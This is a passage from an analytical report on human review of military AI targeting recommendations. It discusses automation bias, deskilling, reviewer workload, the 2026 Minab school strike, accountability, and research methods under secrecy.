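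Checking could decline because of automation bias (too much trust in the machine) or deskilling (losing the ability to do a task unaided after a system has done it for a long time). People may also have too many recommendations to check in the time available, which can happen as easily in a system's first week as in its fifth year.

### Telling the causes apart

Planted errors can help show whether analysts miss mistakes because of automation bias, lost skill or lack of time. Suppose a targeting cell hides 50 wrong entries, such as crane lorries labelled as launchers, among its ordinary nominations. If analysts who see the system's labels catch 20, while colleagues with the same images and the same 15 minutes per entry but no labels catch 35, the difference is automation bias. If both groups catch only 20, but the same people caught 35 before the software arrived, they have probably lost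 skill. If analysts catch 20 with two minutes per entry and 35 with 15, they are short of time.

A rising acceptance rate is not enough to show that people check recommendations less. If developers have improved the model from 60 per cent accuracy to 95, an analyst who now accepts nearly everything may be right to. When organisers hide errors in a test, they know which recommendations are wrong and can measure how many the analyst catches.

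### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training or was still undergoing them.

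In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Their explanation is that complete novices distrust AI, a little knowledge makes people overconfident about it, and more knowledge makes them more discerning. If individuals followed the same pattern as they learned about AI over a career, their checking would get worse before it improved.

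The curve is weaker evidence for that than it looks. It measures how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. There are also few people at its upper end, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Most importantly, it compares different people on one day. Someone who already writes code may differ from a beginner in many ways that five years with a targeting program would not change.

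For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against a visual guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

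Those percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials, but the trial counts cast doubt on this figure. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which makes about 520 trials. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. That should have left about half of the 520, yet they report 516. If the total includes trials in which the algorithm agreed, a cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would count as having rejected correct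 advice.

The cadets may also have resisted bad advice because they were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap in resisting bad advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds measure ability only roughly. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's training but accept that they can't prove it. In their adjusted model, participants' background in AI did not predict mistakes, so general knowledge of AI is probably not the whole explanation.

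Neither experiment can show how years of use affect checking. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and the advice was wrong in a large share of rounds, so the survey did not reproduce a year of agreeing with a program that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. That suggests a long run of good recommendations would reduce checking, but only a study that followed the same reviewers over time could confirm it. The aircraft experiments also leave out errors of omission, such as an analyst overlooking a school bus because the software did not mark it.

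### What happens to skill when software does the looking

Some of the closest civilian evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, because their work resembles scanning drone video. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel while software draws a box around anything that might be a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that adopted AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). They compared 795 from the three months before it arrived with 648 from the three months after, when the doctors were using it on other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000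 colonoscopies.

Such a fall within three months would be alarming if the software caused it. But the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, the stage when they inspect the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. If the doctors were hurrying, the fall could reflect a lack of time rather than a loss of skill.

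A Norwegian trial was better designed to detect a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

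| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got worse. The less experienced doctors' gain at the end almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Six doctors finished with a lower rate than they started with, five with a higher one, and two with about the same.

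The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade afterwards. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software much. It did not improve their detection, and the researchers think they may have been less keen to use it.

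Other medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but they warn that doctors may improve for other reasons over so long a period, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) evaluated six doctors and report that those who had trained with the software later performed better.

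Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested which flying skills they keep in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). According to Werfelman (2015), 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They did worse at mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots usually noticed when an instrument had failed but were "not so good" at working out what was wrong. His team concluded that keeping these mental skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation.

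*Flying the Needles* is less reassuring about manual control. When 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul ones. Long-haul pilots use automation heavily, but they also make only a few flights a month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from lack of practice. The study also compares the groups at only one point in time. In a 1998 Australian survey cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43 per cent of pilots said their manual skills had declined after they moved to more automated aircraft, but people are not reliable judges of their own decline.

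Validating a target is more like a pilot's troubleshooting than holding a steady course, because the analyst has to notice that a label doesn't fit, think of what else the object might be and know where to look for an answer. If Casner's result also applies to analysts, they could remain good at spotting lorries but get worse at asking why one is parked beside a grain store.

The comparison with medicine is also loose in other ways. A doctor can usually learn from a laboratory what a growth was, but an analyst may never learn what was in a building. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, whereas a headquarters that has retired its older programs may have no unaided work to measure. Soldiers also change posts, so one analyst may leave before losing a skill and her successor may never acquire it. A study of individuals would then find no deskilling even though the cell had become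 less able.

Ringquist and Thompson, two instructors at the US Army's staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that officers who repeatedly defer to a system could suffer "moral deskilling" even if its recommendations are accurate. They draw on Aristotle's view that people learn good judgment by exercising it. A commander might accept a defensible estimate of civilian harm hundreds of times and become worse at deciding when harm is excessive, which no detection rate would reveal. The argument is plausible, but they offer no evidence that such deskilling has happened to any officer.

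### Twenty people and 14,400 minutes

A cell of 20 people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, has 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 working minutes a day if each person works one 12-hour shift.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target if everyone only reviews targets | Minutes per reviewer if half the time goes on other work and two people review each target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 36 |
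| 1,000 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

This illustration does not describe any real headquarters. The middle column is based on the assumptions that one person reviews each target, that nobody takes a break or attends a briefing, and that targets are equally difficult and arrive evenly through the day. A real staff might be much larger or have prepared many of its targets weeks earlier. The figure of 5,000 is the daily capacity that Manson attributed to MSS with language models, not a number of strikes.

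The cell would need 100 people to keep spending 14.4 minutes on each target at 5,000 targets a day. It could also divide its time unevenly. With 1,000 targets, it could spend one minute on each of 900 easy ones and 135 minutes on each of the other 100. That works if staff know which targets are hard. If they sort targets by the software's confidence score, a grain lorry misidentified with a score of 0.99 will get the one-minute review.

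The calculation gives the most time people could spend, but they may spend far less. If the cell reviewed 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each, the time B. reported, it would use just over 2 per cent of its minutes, so a lack of staff could hardly explain the haste. Comparing recorded review times with available minutes would help distinguish a shortage of time from the other causes. Kahn and colleagues, however, think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on strikes were probably wrong.

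Over years of use, commanders may ask more of the people who check a system's recommendations. If a cell has coped with 1,000 targets, they may assign it 2,000 or remove ten of its people, leaving less time to check each target. The US Army made a similar choice when it shortened Patriot crews' training after the 1991 Gulf War.

### What might keep people checking

Of the remedies, training has the most relevant experimental evidence, but that evidence is indirect. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to train against overreliance when they learn to use AI. The cadets' results fit this idea, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. A stronger test would give the course to a randomly chosen half of a class and compare how many errors each half caught a year later.

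Screen design could also help. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs make people verify an output independently, whereas overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen could, for example, require an analyst to record what she sees before it shows the system's label. Participants in the aircraft experiments likewise answered before they got advice. An analyst who sees the label first has no answer of her own to defend, so she might follow bad advice more often than those participants did.

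Casner's team recommends countering deskilling by giving pilots more practice, in flight or in a simulator, and teaching them to monitor the automation actively. A targeting cell could practise on old footage with the labels removed. Removing the labels during live work would be riskier, because people may miss things the software would have found. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, for instance, found more polyps when they had software to help them.

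Planting false nominations would keep reviewers alert and measure the share of errors they catch. If a cell planted ten among the 1,000 nominations it handles each day, it would have about 300 tests a month, probably enough to detect a fall in that share from 80 to 70 per cent. The false nominations would have to look real, and the software would have to block any that reviewers accepted from reaching a firing unit.

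Rotating staff could interrupt the habit of accepting recommendations, but it can also remove the people who know a system's faults. Hawley found that the Army moved Patriot soldiers on before they had mastered the job. Swapping tasks within a cell, so that an analyst reviews targets in the morning and investigates past errors in the afternoon, would avoid some of that loss.

Some proposals concern the organisation more than the reviewer. Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, recommends strengthening internal audit trails and giving people the job of challenging assumptions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and allot time for it. Otherwise reviewers may be responsible for harm they cannot prevent. It also recommends that developers look for worsening performance across many cases, which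 a reviewer who sees one case at a time may not notice. But when a cell has 43 seconds per target, training courses and screen design cannot substitute for more staff or fewer nominations.

### The check in a crisis

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a human check works worst when lives depend on it, which is also when people most want one. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers have to decide whether the one in front of them carries explosives or a family. They look at its movements, its timing and what is normal for the area. Santoro says that designers can build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened. He also sees no advantage for the human in an unfamiliar situation, because it is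 new to both the soldier and the model.

He therefore proposes that commanders and designers decide in advance how to balance the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of killing civilians. Operators would no longer be the main safeguard on each decision and would instead watch for signs that the whole system was failing.

The cadets had at most 10 seconds for their first look at each aircraft, so their results suggest that people can resist bad advice under some time pressure. But the cadets were not under fire, and mistakes had no consequences for them.

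A better reply is that Santoro's argument is about an operator who has no more information than the system. An analyst who can phone someone in the town or send another drone can learn more, so her check may be valuable even if she sees less accurately than the software and is more affected by stress. A headquarters can arrange such sources before a crisis and give reviewers the authority to wait for information from them.

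Santoro's alternative also depends on the abilities that long use may weaken. Casner's pilots noticed faults but struggled to diagnose them, and an operator watching a whole targeting system would have to do both. Annett and Giordano add that a military may use the same data systems to recommend strikes and to judge their effects. If so, the person monitoring a failing system could think it was working properly.

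Santoro recommends planning ahead for the software, and planning ahead can also protect the human check. If 5,000 nominations arrive in a day and a cell has time to review only 1,000 at 14 minutes each, somebody should already have decided whether the other 4,000 will wait.

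## Who answers for mistakes, and has that changed?

Suppose the strike on the warehouse goes ahead and kills the grain merchant. The staff who compare before-and-after images are looking for wrecked launchers, so they may miss him, and the first report of his death may come from his family or a journalist. In the US military, the command that carried out the strike normally assesses such a report and can appoint an officer to investigate. If the officer finds fault, superiors can reprimand people, remove them from their posts or send them to a military court. The government can also pay the family without admitting wrongdoing.

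The investigator has to find out what each person saw and did. On the Vincennes, the ship's tapes supplied much of that information. For an AI-DSS, the investigator would need the images, the score, the model version and the threshold used that day, along with a log of who opened the entry and for how long. If the developers have since retrained the model and kept no copy of the old version, nobody can rerun that version to see why it ranked the warehouse third.

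### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

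There is no final count of the dead, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council attribute at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd. The remaining 156, in Minab, match Drop Site's count, though the experts and Drop Site may have used some of the same sources. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of victims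 with details on body bags and caskets.

The school's grounds had belonged to a neighbouring Iranian naval base until 2015, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). By 2017, satellite images showed new walls and entrances between the two, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school. As early as 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when planners drew up the list of targets for the first day.

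The UN experts describe the intelligence differently. They concluded that the United States had acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it properly, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, but an old classification is a fault in the records, whereas a false report about a commander would be a fault in current intelligence.

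Accounts also differ on how much time separated the explosions. According to a photo caption in The Week, the strikes were 40 minutes apart, but witnesses told Drop Site that they came in quick succession. A munitions specialist who studied images of the damage for Reuters also thought the strikes on the school and the base were simultaneous or nearly so. If 40 minutes did pass, someone might have had time to stop the second strike.

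### An investigation without a published report

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. Within days, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Later in March, several news organisations reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake by using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

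Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). This gave the investigator some distance from the people involved, but Admiral Cooper, who ordered the inquiry, headed Central Command.

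By June the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the report as nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing.

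The Pentagon had still not explained the strike by 22 November, according to an Atlantic article relayed by the Russian news site 72news.ru in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). It had moved faster after earlier disasters, releasing a censored report on Flight 655 within seven weeks and one on the Kunduz hospital within seven months, and admitting its mistake in the 2021 Kabul drone strike in under three weeks. These cases were all famous, so they are a poor guide to how it treated less prominent strikes.

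### What is known about the part played by AI

Maven's wide use in the Iran campaign doesn't establish that it contributed to this strike. The specific evidence comes from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. The March reports, as The Week summarises them, blamed old data and did not mention AI.

| Question | What the reporting supports | What is not established |
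|---|---|---|
| Did the site pass through Maven? | Yes. It went in with its outdated classification and emerged as a recommended target for the first day | Whether a model or a person made the recommendation |
| Did AI mistake the school for a military site? | The wrong classification was already in the data that went into Maven | Whether any model examined a recent image of the building |
| Did people rely on Maven too much? | Officials say some Central Command staff did, and that some expected it to flag outdated information | Why they expected this, and whether those people handled the school |
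| Did Maven shorten the work? | It condensed much of the preparation of target lists from hours to several minutes | How long anyone spent on the school |
| Did the software malfunction? | Palantir says there is no evidence that it was at fault | What the investigation's full report concludes |

None of this shows that a language model handled the site, even though the military used Claude elsewhere in the campaign.

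Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. If staff wrongly thought Maven checked the age of its data, the program could have worked as its makers intended and still made people less careful.

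After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This shows that an automatic check was feasible within months. Whether it would have caught this error depends on which data it could access. The analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system, but a comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts want, could have revealed the school.

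### The commander's duty and everyone else's work

The law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They keep this duty even if one company writes the software, another connects it to the military's data and a dozen analysts work on the target's entry. Human Rights Watch says the rule applied to the war in Iran as customary law. The 2026 targeting doctrine also holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use.

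A commander can be criminally liable for ordering an unlawful attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he can also be liable if he knew or should have known about crimes by his subordinates and did not prevent or punish them. This second kind of liability is hard to apply to software errors because a program can't commit a crime. If a model mislabels a school and everyone who relied on it acted in good faith, there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for.

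Criminal liability also depends heavily on what a person knew. Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, and an honest mistake is generally not a war crime. When many people share the work, the rule stays the same but is harder to apply to any one of them. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab is not known to have helped choose the target in 2026, and the officers who approved it may never have learned that anyone had questioned the classification.

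The UN experts thought the failure went beyond negligence. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had aimed at the school building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which made the attack a war crime. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Their finding is about a state, and it rests on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. To convict an officer, a prosecutor would need to prove what that officer knew, and the Pentagon has not published the evidence. The US State Department said it gives the findings no credibility.

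Punishment has usually been light, even when the facts were public. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted nobody after the Kunduz strike, and it disciplined nobody after the Kabul strike. The Pentagon has announced no punishment over Minab, and in October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers complained to Hegseth of an "apparent lack of action and accountability".

The state is easier to hold responsible in principle, because it answers for its armed forces regardless of what each officer knew, but it is hard to make it pay. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law protects the government from claims over combat, and the court extended that protection to the contractors. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian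 victims' families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without accepting liability. Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site told NPR that Washington had announced no compensation for Minab. The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times reported in *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* that Iran has filed cases in the United States and several European countries. The American case is likely to face the same legal obstacle as the Flight 655 suit.

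### The offices that were supposed to catch errors

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent and respond to civilian harm, under a programme that began in 2022. Their work included mapping where civilians live and gather, estimating how many might be present and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. Commanders didn't have to consult the teams, but had come to do so routinely.

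Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. According to the Los Angeles Times, he cut their staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the school before the strike. Officials attributed this to both the lack of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so restoring the team's staff would not have been enough on its own to get the school reviewed.

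The cuts still made a thorough review much less practical. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck in the first 24 hours, would take about 167 hours of work. Ten people could do that in just over two eight-hour days, while one person would need more than four working weeks. Officials don't know whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school, but the team's job included looking for the kind of civilian site the database had missed. Cooper has since told Congress that his command is working to improve in this area, and it held a symposium on the subject in October.

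The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) could have tested for a different weakness, which is that staff may wrongly expect MSS to catch outdated targets. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of major military systems and report the results independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. In an operational test, evaluators could put outdated entries among the targets and see whether staff noticed them or assumed the program would. That could expose the problem before a war. An accuracy test of the vision model would not, because the model might read every image correctly while staff relied on an old classification.

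Legal review of new weapons is another possible check. The United States has not ratified the protocol whose Article 36 requires such reviews, but it conducts them under its own policy. The ICRC believes the reviews should also cover software that influences how forces use weapons. One counterargument is that an AI-DSS supplies information, as a map does, and that lawyers already examine individual strikes.

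Even a compulsory review of MSS might not have prevented the strike on the school. Reviewers normally ask whether a system can do its job lawfully, and MSS could pass while drawing on a database with an entry a decade out of date. To catch the problem, they would also have to examine how data reach MSS and what its users think it checks. They would have to repeat this as the software changed. Palantir altered a relevant part of it within seven months of the strike.

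Congress can question all these offices, but the Pentagon controls much of what lawmakers see. A memo of 3 March barred support for congressional trips to Central Command's region without Hegseth's personal approval, according to 72news.ru. The Pentagon refused visits by Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican.

The House committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline for as long as it maintains that the investigation is unfinished. A fixed date would be harder to avoid. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the release of reports on Minab and other cases of civilian harm. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain in mid-November.

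In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, proposed Hegseth's impeachment, partly for dismantling civilian protections. The House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, according to Tehran Times. Democrats won both chambers in the elections and will take over the defence committees on 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. They will then be able to issue subpoenas, which are stronger than the letters they have sent so far.

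### Three views of responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some acts of an autonomous weapon, because its programmers could not foresee them, its commander could not control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. With decision support, a person still approves the strike, so critics make the more modest argument that too many people and programs contribute to a recommendation for anyone to trace who is responsible.

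For that to be true of a particular strike, the records must be missing or the model must be so opaque that even an investigator with full access can't explain the result. The Minab strike doesn't yet fit that description. The officials described the disaster as an accumulation of smaller decisions, but investigators apparently identified many of them, including a note in the wrong system, a compressed schedule and a decision to leave out the civilian-harm team. The public can't trace responsibility, mainly because the Pentagon has withheld the report. If the full report says that nobody could work out why Maven recommended the school, the argument will be much stronger.

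Madeleine Clare Elish fears the opposite, that one person will be blamed too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the system and the organisation behind it avoid blame. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 is a plausible example, since his crews had done what the Army taught them.

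To decide whether an operator is in this position, one has to know how much time she had, what her screen showed, what her instructors told her, whether she could refuse, and whom the organisation punished. At Minab, "over-reliance on AI" could easily become a charge against the staff who trusted Maven, and not against the leaders who set the schedule and cut the reviewers. But an officer who had an hour and ignored a clear warning on her screen would deserve much of the blame.

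The third view is that responsibility can stay clear if people exercise control before anyone uses the system. The Modern War Institute essay on meaningful human control makes a version of this argument about designers and campaign planners. People decide to buy the program, connect it to a database, train its users for a certain number of hours and use it in a campaign. Each of them can answer for their decision, even if the officer who approves a strike has only a minute. Britain's JSP 936 is meant to make this possible by naming a responsible person for each stage of a system's life.

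This works only if the approvals have names and dates, the people who gave them knew the risks and could have chosen otherwise, and some outside body can question them. It also suits dismissal or political censure better than prosecution, because it is hard to prove that someone who cut a team a year earlier knew which building would be hit. In the Minab case, the public knows who cut the civilian-harm teams, but not who, if anyone, was supposed to tell Central Command's planners that Maven would not check the age of its data.

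## How can change over years be studied when most records are secret?

To find out whether a headquarters checks its targets less carefully than it did five years ago, a researcher needs evidence from both dates. Armed forces usually keep the recent evidence secret, and often nobody collected the older evidence. The longitudinal case study, which compares one organisation or system with itself at successive times over a long period, fits the question best. It removes many differences in law and military culture that would confuse a comparison between, say, an American headquarters and an Israeli one.

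### Building a longitudinal case study

The researcher first decides what belongs to the case. The software under the name "Project Maven," for example, kept changing. Kraus writes in his review of Manson's book that when Google's contract ended in 2019, the team kept using Google's algorithms while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

A study's starting date also affects its conclusions. Manson's account begins in Afghanistan a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Drew Cukor was working with Google Earth and Excel tables. In 2011 he helped introduce Palantir's data platform there. By combining sources, its users learned that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. A study that began in 2017 might credit Maven with combining data when an earlier program had already done so. A narrower case, such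 as how one corps's targeting cell handles a nomination, is easier to follow through changes of software.

Next, the researcher divides the years into periods, preferably before seeing the results. The arrival of a new system, a change of commander and the start of a war are natural breaks. One period should predate the software, as a baseline, and each should include ordinary days. Comparing the 18th Airborne Corps's busiest day of helping Ukraine with a quiet week in 2020 would mostly show the effect of workload.

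The researcher then asks the same questions about every period, such as the four points of comparison, and keeps the definitions fixed. For example, a second feed inside the same program doesn't become "a second source" just because the unit starts calling it one. If there is no evidence for a period, the researcher records the answer as "unknown" rather than assuming that earlier crews followed their manual. That assumption would make the past look stricter than it was and make every later lapse look like a decline.

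Written rules and actual practice need to be studied separately. A directive is evidence of what superiors required, while a log or an eyewitness account is evidence of what people did. A difference between a 2018 manual and a soldier's memories of 2026 is not reliable evidence of change over time, because practice probably already differed from the manual in 2018.

### What other methods add

A case study can draw on several other methods, each with its own typical error.

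| Method | Strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal case study | Puts rules, events and habits in order within one organisation | Treating one organisation's history as a general law |
| Repeated surveys | Ask many people the same question at set intervals | Mistaking a change in who answers for a change of mind |
| Observation of exercises | Lets the observer time reviews and see what analysts open | Assuming people act the same when the targets are real and nobody is watching |
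| Interviews | Reveal shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Relying on memory, and on whoever is willing to talk |
| Comparison of doctrine texts | Gives exact wording with a date | Taking a new text for a new practice |

The survey error is easy to make in armed forces because soldiers change posts often. Suppose four of the ten analysts in a cell distrust the software. If two of the four leave and two trusting newcomers replace them, distrust falls from 40 to 20 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. Surveying the same ten people each year would avoid the error, but after a few years hardly any of them would still be in the cell.

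A single round of interviews can reveal a gap between rules and practice but not how it developed. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, mostly from outside defence, in March and April 2026 about using AI to build software. In one government ministry, 94 per cent of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies. The researchers used the answers to build a scale with five levels for each of eight dimensions, including human oversight. Interviewing the same organisations every year could show change. The researchers had earlier used a single maturity scale but abandoned it because it hid too much variation. A single score for military oversight would also hide variation, since a force can tighten its approvals while its checks get shorter.

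Doctrine texts need careful reading because they can cover both current practice and possible future challenges. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), doctrine rests on existing capabilities and reflects best practice and validated lessons. A new passage therefore often describes a change that units made before the passage was published. But the same manual, signed on 13 November 2025, established "futures chapters" for possible future challenges, so a reader comparing editions could mistake a forecast for a description of practice.

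Missing editions also make changes hard to date. The targeting doctrine of September 2024 is unpublished, so it is often impossible to tell whether that edition or the one of April 2026 introduced a change. Other texts become public late, such as the manual of target development standards, which was already six months old when Aftergood reported on it in November 2016.

### How AutoNorms and Manson worked around secrecy

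AutoNorms, a research project led by Ingvild Bode, examines how the everyday handling of AI weapons changes ideas of what is acceptable in war. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who wrote their report for the project, explain that AutoNorms is designed to study practices in four states (China, Japan, Russia and the United States) and four settings: military, transnational political (such as UN talks), dual-use (technology with both civilian and military uses) and the popular imagination.

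The team began in 2020 and could not watch exercises in Russia or China. Ruigrok says its members instead observed UN meetings and talked with diplomats on the sidelines. Over time this earned them invitations to meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They also read company brochures and press releases, and compared military systems with similar civilian products, whose technical documents are often easier to get.

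Attending meetings for years helped researchers notice what they could have missed at a single one. For example, China at first backed calls for a treaty against some AI weapons, and it became clear only later that its proposed ban excluded much of what armed forces were already doing.

The evidence is thinnest for military use, which matters most for oversight of targeting. Brochures describe what a company hopes to sell, and civilian products can show what software is able to do but not who must approve a strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that without privileged access it is hard to identify the exact role of an AI decision support system in a particular use of force, and they present their findings as indicative of trends. The project is therefore better at showing which practices states have come to accept than whether reviews have become shorter.

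Manson had a narrower subject and much closer access to it. Maven was exempt from information requests, so she based her history of it on hundreds of interviews. Her sources described events that might never appear in an official file, such as troops in Somalia disconnecting the software. Kraus praises her for setting out conflicting accounts, but says leaders of a military project may sometimes have given her a curated view.

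Readers can partly allow for bias in public statements by asking whom each statement helps. People who worked on Maven had little reason to exaggerate its early failures. Their admission that more than half of its detections were wrong therefore deserves more weight than a team member's claim that Google's resistance led to ten Afghan deaths.

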